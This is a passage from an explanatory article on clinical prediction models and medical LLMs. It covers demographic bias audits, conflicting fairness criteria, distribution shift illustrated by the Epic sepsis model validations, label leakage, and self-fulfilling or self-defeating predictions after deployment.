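The rate of changed answers can also hide a real bias. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller with probability p for a man and q for an otherwise identical woman. Two runs for the man will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs for the woman with probability 2q(1 − q). One run for each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

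(p − q)²

If p is 50% and q is 40%, repeated runs for the same patient disagree 49% of the time, and runs for the man and the woman disagree 50% of the time, so a serious difference in treatment raises the disagreement rate by only one percentage point. Researchers therefore need to check whether the answers change in a consistent direction, which the ratios in *EQUITRIAGE* measure.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no clear bias in pain treatment when they tested 17 models on 56 written cases. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, while others suggested them only through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Differences in rated pain were at most one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were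 less precise, and a smaller first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Other results vary with the model, the task and the characteristic changed:

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
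| *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) | A phrase about the patient's background, added to medical questions | 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed |
| *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* | Race and sex, in emergency triage | On a five-level scale, a Claude 3 model gave Black men more urgent ratings than Asian men, by 0.4 of a level on average; Llama 3.1 rated them the same |
| *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* | Sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, in three Chinese LLMs | One model suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients |

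Patients' income has also affected which tests models recommend. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a 2025 study of nine LLMs and 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often when the description gave the patient a high income. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit that checked changed answers against the patients' actual outcomes. Mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

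A changed answer in these tests doesn't always show bias, because sex and age affect which diseases are likely. The tests also keep the rest of the case the same, whereas in real life a doctor may have taken a Black patient's history less carefully or recorded less of the pain. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that few aspects of race are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. Most of the models in these audits were also small or now have successors.

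### Remedies and their limits

The best remedy depends on the cause. If the label is bad, the remedy is to replace it with a better one, and Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this can work without any change to the training method. But this requires data for a better label. Records contain plenty of data on chronic conditions, but they don't include the diseases that doctors missed. To find those, researchers would have to test a sample of patients from every group, including people who seemed healthy, which is expensive.

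Collecting more varied data helps when a group has too few examples. Reweighting is an easier substitute that makes errors on the smaller group count for more during training. In the skin example, a weight of 19 would give the 50 photographs of dark skin as much influence as the other 950. But reweighting adds no new information, and the model may simply memorise those 50 photographs. Neither method corrects biased labels, and training on more of these labels may only make the model learn the bias more precisely.

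Developers can also hide the patient's identity from the model. When *EQUITRIAGE* removed names, ages and sexes from the cases, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 0.5% of pairs, down from 11.7% and about the same as when nothing changed. Its agreement with the original triage decisions fell slightly. But age is medically important, and when the researchers put it back, DeepSeek-V3.1 again gave women less urgent ratings more often than men. Hiding identity is much harder with images, because race seems to be detectable almost anywhere in an image. It may not be simple even with numbers, since *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can predict a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

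Developers could also use a different threshold for each group, such as a lower one for women if the model misses disease in them more often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems with this. Small groups don't provide enough data to set a threshold reliably, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when developers combine race, sex, age and insurance. Some people also don't fit into a single racial category. If the model ranks patients better in one group than in another, equalizing error rates may require deliberately making it worse for the first group.

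A correction that works in one hospital may also fail in another. In a 2024 study of medical images in *Nature Medicine*, Yuzhe Yang, Marzyeh Ghassemi and others found that methods that removed gaps between patient groups on data like the training data often did not remove them at other hospitals. This would be expected if the gaps depend on who comes to a hospital and how its doctors record disease, as the reversed pattern in the NIH collection suggests.

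### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Even with perfect labels, developers would have to decide what equal treatment means. It could mean equal error rates, with the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. It could also mean calibration within each group, so that among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome in every group. For a yes-or-no flag, calibration requires the same positive predictive value in each group.

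Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both. Among 1,000 people in each group, it gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag means something different in each group. To raise the positive predictive value in group B to 67% without missing more disease, the model would have to flag only 40 healthy people there instead of 90. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy people it flags, would then be 4.4% in group B and 10% in group A. The general relationship is

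false positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that calibration and equal error rates can both hold only in special cases, such as when the model makes no errors or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

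They also point out that a model can satisfy either standard and still preserve a bias in its labels. If group B's lower rate of disease is partly due to missed diagnoses, both measures will be misleading. A model can also pass one test and fail another. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women less urgent ratings than otherwise identical men, yet its ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for both sexes.

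The choice of fairness measure should depend on which error does the most harm. If a tool is used to decide who waits longest in an emergency department, the main danger is a missed illness, so equal sensitivity across patient groups matters most. If it is used to allocate a fixed number of places in a programme, the fairest test may be whether people from different groups with the same score are equally ill, which is the test Obermeyer and colleagues used.

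### From unequal accuracy to harm

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy on stored images or written cases, with no clinician involved. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) distinguishes bias in a model's performance from disparity in the quality of care, and notes that there was no agreed way to measure routinely whether using a biased model would lead to such disparity. Clinicians might catch a model's mistakes, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, deliberately biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

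The cost-based algorithm comes closest to demonstrated harm, because a hospital was using it to offer patients extra care. Sicker Black patients were less likely to get that care than they should have been, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whether those who missed out became more ill or died sooner. The researchers who studied nine LLMs had not yet tested them in hospitals when Mount Sinai described their work.

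An unequal model could also be an improvement if care without it is more unequal. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. An LLM that gave men and women the same advice might narrow that gap if doctors followed it equally for both. To find out, researchers would have to compare how men and women are treated in departments with and without the tool.

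## Why do models that tested well fail in other hospitals or later years?

A model can work well for every group of patients at the hospital that supplied its training data and still fail elsewhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: patients differ from place to place, the way clinicians and machines measure them also varies between places, and both patients and measurements change over time. A successful external validation therefore shows only that a model worked in one place during one period.

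### Three kinds of distribution shift

A risk model estimates P(y | x), the chance of an outcome y in a patient with recorded features x, such as age, pulse and blood results. Distribution shift can change how common each kind of patient is, P(x), how common the outcome is, P(y), or the chance of the outcome in patients with the same features, P(y | x).

The mix of patients changes when a tool moves from a specialist clinic to the general public. Developers trained one skin-cancer system on photographs of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy. Challen and colleagues expected it to do worse at screening the general population, whose lesions look different. The mix also affects the AUC directly, because ranking patients by risk is harder when they are more alike.

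A change in how common the disease is tends to make all the probabilities too high or too low. Suppose a model learned from a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, and it gives a patient a 20% risk. At a hospital where only 2% have sepsis, but patients with and without it otherwise look the same as before, the correct risk comes from

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

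A 20% risk means odds of 0.25. The prevalence odds fall from 0.075 to 0.020, and the patient's odds fall by the same proportion, to about 0.07. The correct risk is therefore about 6%, but the screen would still show 20%.

When treatment improves, the relationship between risk factors and outcomes changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients were getting older, which raised their scores, but better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had probably made the same risk factors less deadly. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the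 AUC would have missed the problem.

### Changes in recording and equipment

A model receives only what people record, and people record things differently. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share reported to be using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician examined them. Clinicians who reported more use had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurements can make predictions worse if the model was trained on less careful ones.

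New software or a new laboratory process can have the same effect. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed clinical AI systems after hospitals had started using them, and found that worsening calibration was more strongly associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which data were available than with changes in the patients. These associations don't prove that the data problems caused the decline.

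Models can also rely on misleading clues from the equipment. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients by scanner and by details such as the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. This is an example of the shortcut learning described earlier. Such a model would lose most of its apparent skill at a hospital that used one scanner for everyone.

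Clinic conditions can matter as much as the scanner. Google's software for finding diabetic eye disease in photographs had reached over 90% accuracy before it went to clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics and found that local conditions affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. Even if the software reads clear photographs well, those too poor to grade still need a specialist.

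The software could still be useful despite these difficulties. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The software was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, some because their images could not be graded.

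### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented failure is that of a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to much of the US hospital market. The model regularly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

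In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 hospitalisations, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (sensitivity 33%). Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value 12%.

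With the same sensitivity and specificity, 10,000 patients would produce these alarms at two different rates of sepsis:

| | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 231 | 66 |
| False alarms | 1,581 | 1,666 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 4% |

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also lowered sensitivity below 33%, and it would not have changed the AUC.

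Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what the model added. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021), Epic says clinicians might otherwise have missed these patients. The researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of these patients, so its benefit depends on how much work a hospital will accept to find one.

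Part of the gap between the two AUCs came from how Epic labelled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but said the company had trained the model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

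### Predicting what doctors already suspect

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by calculating the model's accuracy with three time cutoffs, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
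| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test used in suspected sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor was already worried. Researchers call this label leakage. An alert that arrives after the doctor has acted improves the model's accuracy figures but is of little use.

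The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's accuracy. An earlier cutoff leaves the model with fewer test results, and because each patient was given their highest score before the cutoff, patients who never had such an order had longer to reach a high score. Still, there is little evidence that the original model could warn doctors about patients they did not already suspect. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. Outcomes matter separately from accuracy, because an alert might also speed up treatment that a doctor was only considering.

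Leakage also makes a model depend on local habits. If doctors at another hospital order blood cultures later, the score will probably rise later too.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the study set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

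| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, so leakage explains much less of its performance. However, the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, which leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated.

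The four health systems in the table needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The earlier prevalence calculation is only a starting point, because specificity also differed between the systems. MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value than Michigan, because its specificity was much better. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6%.

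Sepsis may be easier to recognise in hospitals whose patients are otherwise less ill. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model in nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In more than two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and such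 patients are relatively easy to tell apart from very ill ones. The higher figure could therefore mislead a hospital that wants help with patients on its wards.

At a threshold that balanced false alarms and missed cases, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment began, although the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

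Every hospital in the two studies had trained the revised model on its own patients, so neither study can show how well the model works without local training. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How common is the drop?

Sepsis is an extreme case, but some loss of accuracy is normal. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the developers' data to 0.64 in new patients. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another than the patients in the developers' data were.

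Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled independent tests of Epic's models, including these four:

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
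| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The deterioration model still performed well on average, but its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across patient groups. The end-of-life comparison is rather unfair to Epic, because two of the three independent studies included only cancer patients. In the third, which included more than 215,000 older adults, the AUC was 0.82.

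A model's calibration usually worsens more than its ranking of patients. Researchers tested a model for predicting death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, and its average AUC was a respectable 0.77. But their results implied that the number of deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. A thyroid-cancer model described in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) had an AUC of almost 0.90 at another hospital, but the number of cases there was only 61% of the number predicted.

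Published results may understate these problems. Some journals want an external validation with every new model, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that this encourages researchers to report results from one favourable setting.

### Kidney-injury models over nine years

A model can also lose accuracy over time in the hospitals where it was developed. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on patients from each of the next nine years.

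All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with AUCs around 0.75. But kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models predicted too many cases. A model that kept predicting the original rate would have overestimated the number of cases by 24%. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

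Falling rates of kidney injury explained much of the overprediction. The links between patients' features and kidney injury also changed, at the same time as the differences between the types of model grew. More flexible methods seem to have been less affected by these changes, but that may not be true for other diseases. In Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), one kind of regression model for predicting death drifted about as little as the random forest.

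### Why doctors don't notice

One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a predicted risk was accurate. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% stays well, the true risk could have been 20% or 6%. The tool will also still seem sensible, because sicker patients tend to get higher scores.

Even a year of experience may not show a doctor how often a tool's alarms are true. Suppose a doctor sees 20 flagged patients a year. The chance of seeing no more than one true alarm is about 25% if the tool's positive predictive value is 13%, and about 81% if it is 4%. A year with only one true alarm is therefore quite possible with either tool. A doctor who moves between wards may also never learn how some of the patients fared.

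Missed cases are even harder to count because they produce no alert to remember. If a patient becomes septic two days later under another team, nobody has an obvious reason to look up the old score. Hospitals used Epic's original model for about three years before the Michigan validation was published, and finding the problem took records from tens of thousands of patients. A later section describes methods for detecting drift and retraining models, which rely on such pooled records.

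### Confident answers about unfamiliar patients

A doctor who meets an unfamiliar kind of patient can become more cautious. Many models can't, because they calculate a probability from whatever numbers they receive. As a simplified example, suppose a regression model predicts acute kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4 − 2c))

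Suppose a formula estimates the risk of new kidney injury from a patient's creatinine level, and every patient in the training data had a level between 1 and 3. The formula gives a risk of 12% at a level of 1 and 88% at a level of 3. The hospital then uses it on a dialysis patient with long-standing kidney failure and a stable level of 6. The formula gives a risk of 99.97%, although the patient has no new injury and the training data included no similar patients. Its predictions become more certain as levels move further outside the range in the training data.

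A model made of decision trees would fail differently. Its highest dividing line would be below 3, so it would treat a level of 6 like a level of 3 and give a risk of about 88%. That estimate is less extreme, but the data don't support it any better. An image classifier that must choose between five skin diseases has a similar problem when it is shown a sixth, because its probabilities for the five have to add up to 100%.

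In all these cases, the probability describes patients like those in the training data but doesn't show whether this patient is one of them. The tool needs a separate check for that, so that it can abstain when a patient is unfamiliar. However, abstaining can leave patients with sepsis without a reliable warning. Epic advises against relying on the revised sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that period, so the model could not reliably warn of their sepsis.

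## How can an accurate prediction make care worse?

A prediction can mislead a clinician even when the model is accurate and the patient closely resembles those in the training data. A model trained on records estimates what happened to similar patients under the care they received, but a clinician choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen to this patient under each available option. These outcomes can differ greatly when care strongly affects them.

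### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of patients, neural networks predicted deaths more accurately than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77, but the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on real patients.

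The reason was a rule discovered in a less accurate system that learned readable rules. This rule, mentioned earlier, was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. It was true in the data because these patients usually received intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A tool that used the rule to keep people with asthma out of hospital would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

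The team could have corrected the asthma error in the neural networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because it could not see what similar errors remained. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

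log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for ten pairs of features

Anyone can plot each factor's contribution as a graph and see whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, and the researchers could correct this by setting asthma's contribution to zero or redrawing the graph by hand. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on these data.

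Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, adds heart disease. It reports that the 1990s networks had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them. The team therefore seems to have been right to be cautious.

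People can catch an error in a readable model only if someone finds the pattern odd. If extra care had halved the apparent danger of cancer, the graph would still have shown that cancer raised the risk of death, and a doctor might have accepted it. The repair also relies on expert judgement, since the data don't show how patients with asthma would have fared at home. The repaired model would probably be less accurate than the original on the old records, because patients with asthma did die less often. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to forecast deaths under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

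### Predictions that make themselves come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most. Those patients die sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model still ranks patients well.

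The example is hypothetical, but doctors treating small cell lung cancer do use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model, together with its decision threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. They separately define it as harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

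A small example shows how a model can have both properties. Groups A and B each contain 100 patients, and under usual treatment 60 die in A and 20 in B. A model gives everyone in A a higher risk than everyone in B. The 80 deaths and 120 survivors make 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 80 = 4,800 of them correctly and ties on 4,000, in which both patients belong to the same group. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 6,800 ÷ 9,600, or 0.71. The hospital then acts on the predictions in one of three ways:

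| Policy | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | AUC | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment for everyone | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | – |
| Withhold treatment from A as futile | 90 | 20 | 0.85 | 30 more |
| Give A extra care | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 40 fewer |
| Give B extra care | 60 | 10 | 0.77 | 10 fewer |

Withholding treatment from group A raises the AUC and kills 30 people. Extra care for group A saves 40 people but makes the model look no better than guessing. Extra care for group B also raises the AUC, and it saves 10 people. Accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't measure benefit, and a hospital that relied on it could keep the most harmful of these policies and abandon the one that saves the most lives.

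Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps everyone and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling, no matter how accurate it was before. It is also harmful if everyone used to receive the treatment. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

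In this setting, only one group's treatment changed, so someone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUC whether patients were harmed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose this check for tools that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. Few real tools meet the assumptions, since doctors usually treated some patients and not others, and most models use many features.

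Calibration is more informative in the example. The model predicts 60 deaths in A, so either 90 or 20 actual deaths would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far, because a model could help doctors stop a burdensome treatment that has no effect on survival. But good calibration after deployment is not evidence that a tool has improved the outcome it predicts. Poor calibration is also ambiguous, because distribution shift unrelated to the tool can cause it too.

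### Predictions that prevent what they predict

When a prediction prompts care that prevents the predicted outcome, the prediction appears wrong. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning counts as a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same effect in models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the better a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

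Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published model based on hospital records to simulate how acting on predictions affects measured accuracy. They assumed that clinicians would treat some flagged patients who had previously gone untreated, and that treatment would prevent some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's underlying predictive ability had not changed. In a further simulation, a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of treatment caused errors of about 40% in the measured sensitivity and about 65% in the measured positive predictive value.

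Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful use could also help explain poor results such as the original Epic sepsis model's at Michigan. Successful use probably explains little of the Michigan results, because the AUC in the later study there depended heavily on which predictions the researchers counted, and better treatment can't cause a difference between two analyses of the same patients.

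### Evidence from patients in a coma

The closest real-world evidence of self-fulfilling predictions comes from clinicians' own forecasts, not from machine-learning tools. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often predict that a comatose patient will not recover, and then withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) considers how this affects medical knowledge, since the patient's death hides the mistake if the prediction was wrong.

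*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how the outcome happens. If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, a patient who could have recovered and one who would have died a week later anyway both die, and their records look alike. Training a model on these records would count both predictions as correct.

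In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many deaths continued treatment might have prevented. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when limits on care might have contributed. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

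| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Share of the 1,431 deaths |
|---|---|
| All below 1% | 36.2% |
| At least one was 1% or more | 63.8% |
| All were 1% or more | 15.9% |
| At least one was 10% or more | 14.2% |

The 63.8% figure has a low threshold, since only one expert had to see a 1% chance. All the experts put the chance at 10% or more in just 18 cases. The estimates are also opinions, and the experts knew the patients had died. The study shows that doctors can't safely treat all these deaths as proof of a correct prediction, but it can't show how many patients would have lived.

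*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with later outcomes in 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose after three days, and their life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had no pupil or corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor outlook. But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days did well.

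This suggests that careful predictions from several tests are usually right, and that acting on one early sign is dangerous. But the sample is small. Even if all 33 patients who did well had received at least two tests, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The researchers also excluded 39 patients because their life support was withdrawn early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes, so a large bias is less likely but still possible.

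### Retraining on data the model has changed

Hospitals often retrain a model when its predictions stop matching outcomes, but this can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them don't get ECMO and die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but no one could learn this from the new data because none of them received it.

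Retraining can also undo a benefit. In the two-group example, extra care reduced deaths in A to 20, the same as in B. A model retrained on those results would predict a 20% risk for both groups, which would be perfectly calibrated for its training data. If the hospital then stopped the extra care because A's predicted risk was no longer higher than B's, deaths in A would return to 60.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid and colleagues used a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems to estimate the effect on accuracy. They varied how often clinicians acted on predictions and how well their treatments worked, and kept each model's sensitivity at 90%.

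| Scenario | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hospitals use a model that predicts death, then retrain it once | Its specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Hospitals use a kidney-injury model, then build a model that predicts death | The new model's specificity is 8% to 15% lower |
| Hospitals use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Two models used on the same patients can interfere with each other. If one model's warning leads a doctor to prevent kidney failure, the treatment may also prevent a death that the other model would otherwise have predicted correctly. A hospital with many tools could therefore make one less accurate by introducing another, even if both help patients.

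The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from intensive care records, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how well the resulting treatment will work. Within those limits, Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that always preserved accuracy. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. Without that record, later developers can't tell patients who were never in danger from patients who were saved because of a warning.

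### Models that preserve old practice

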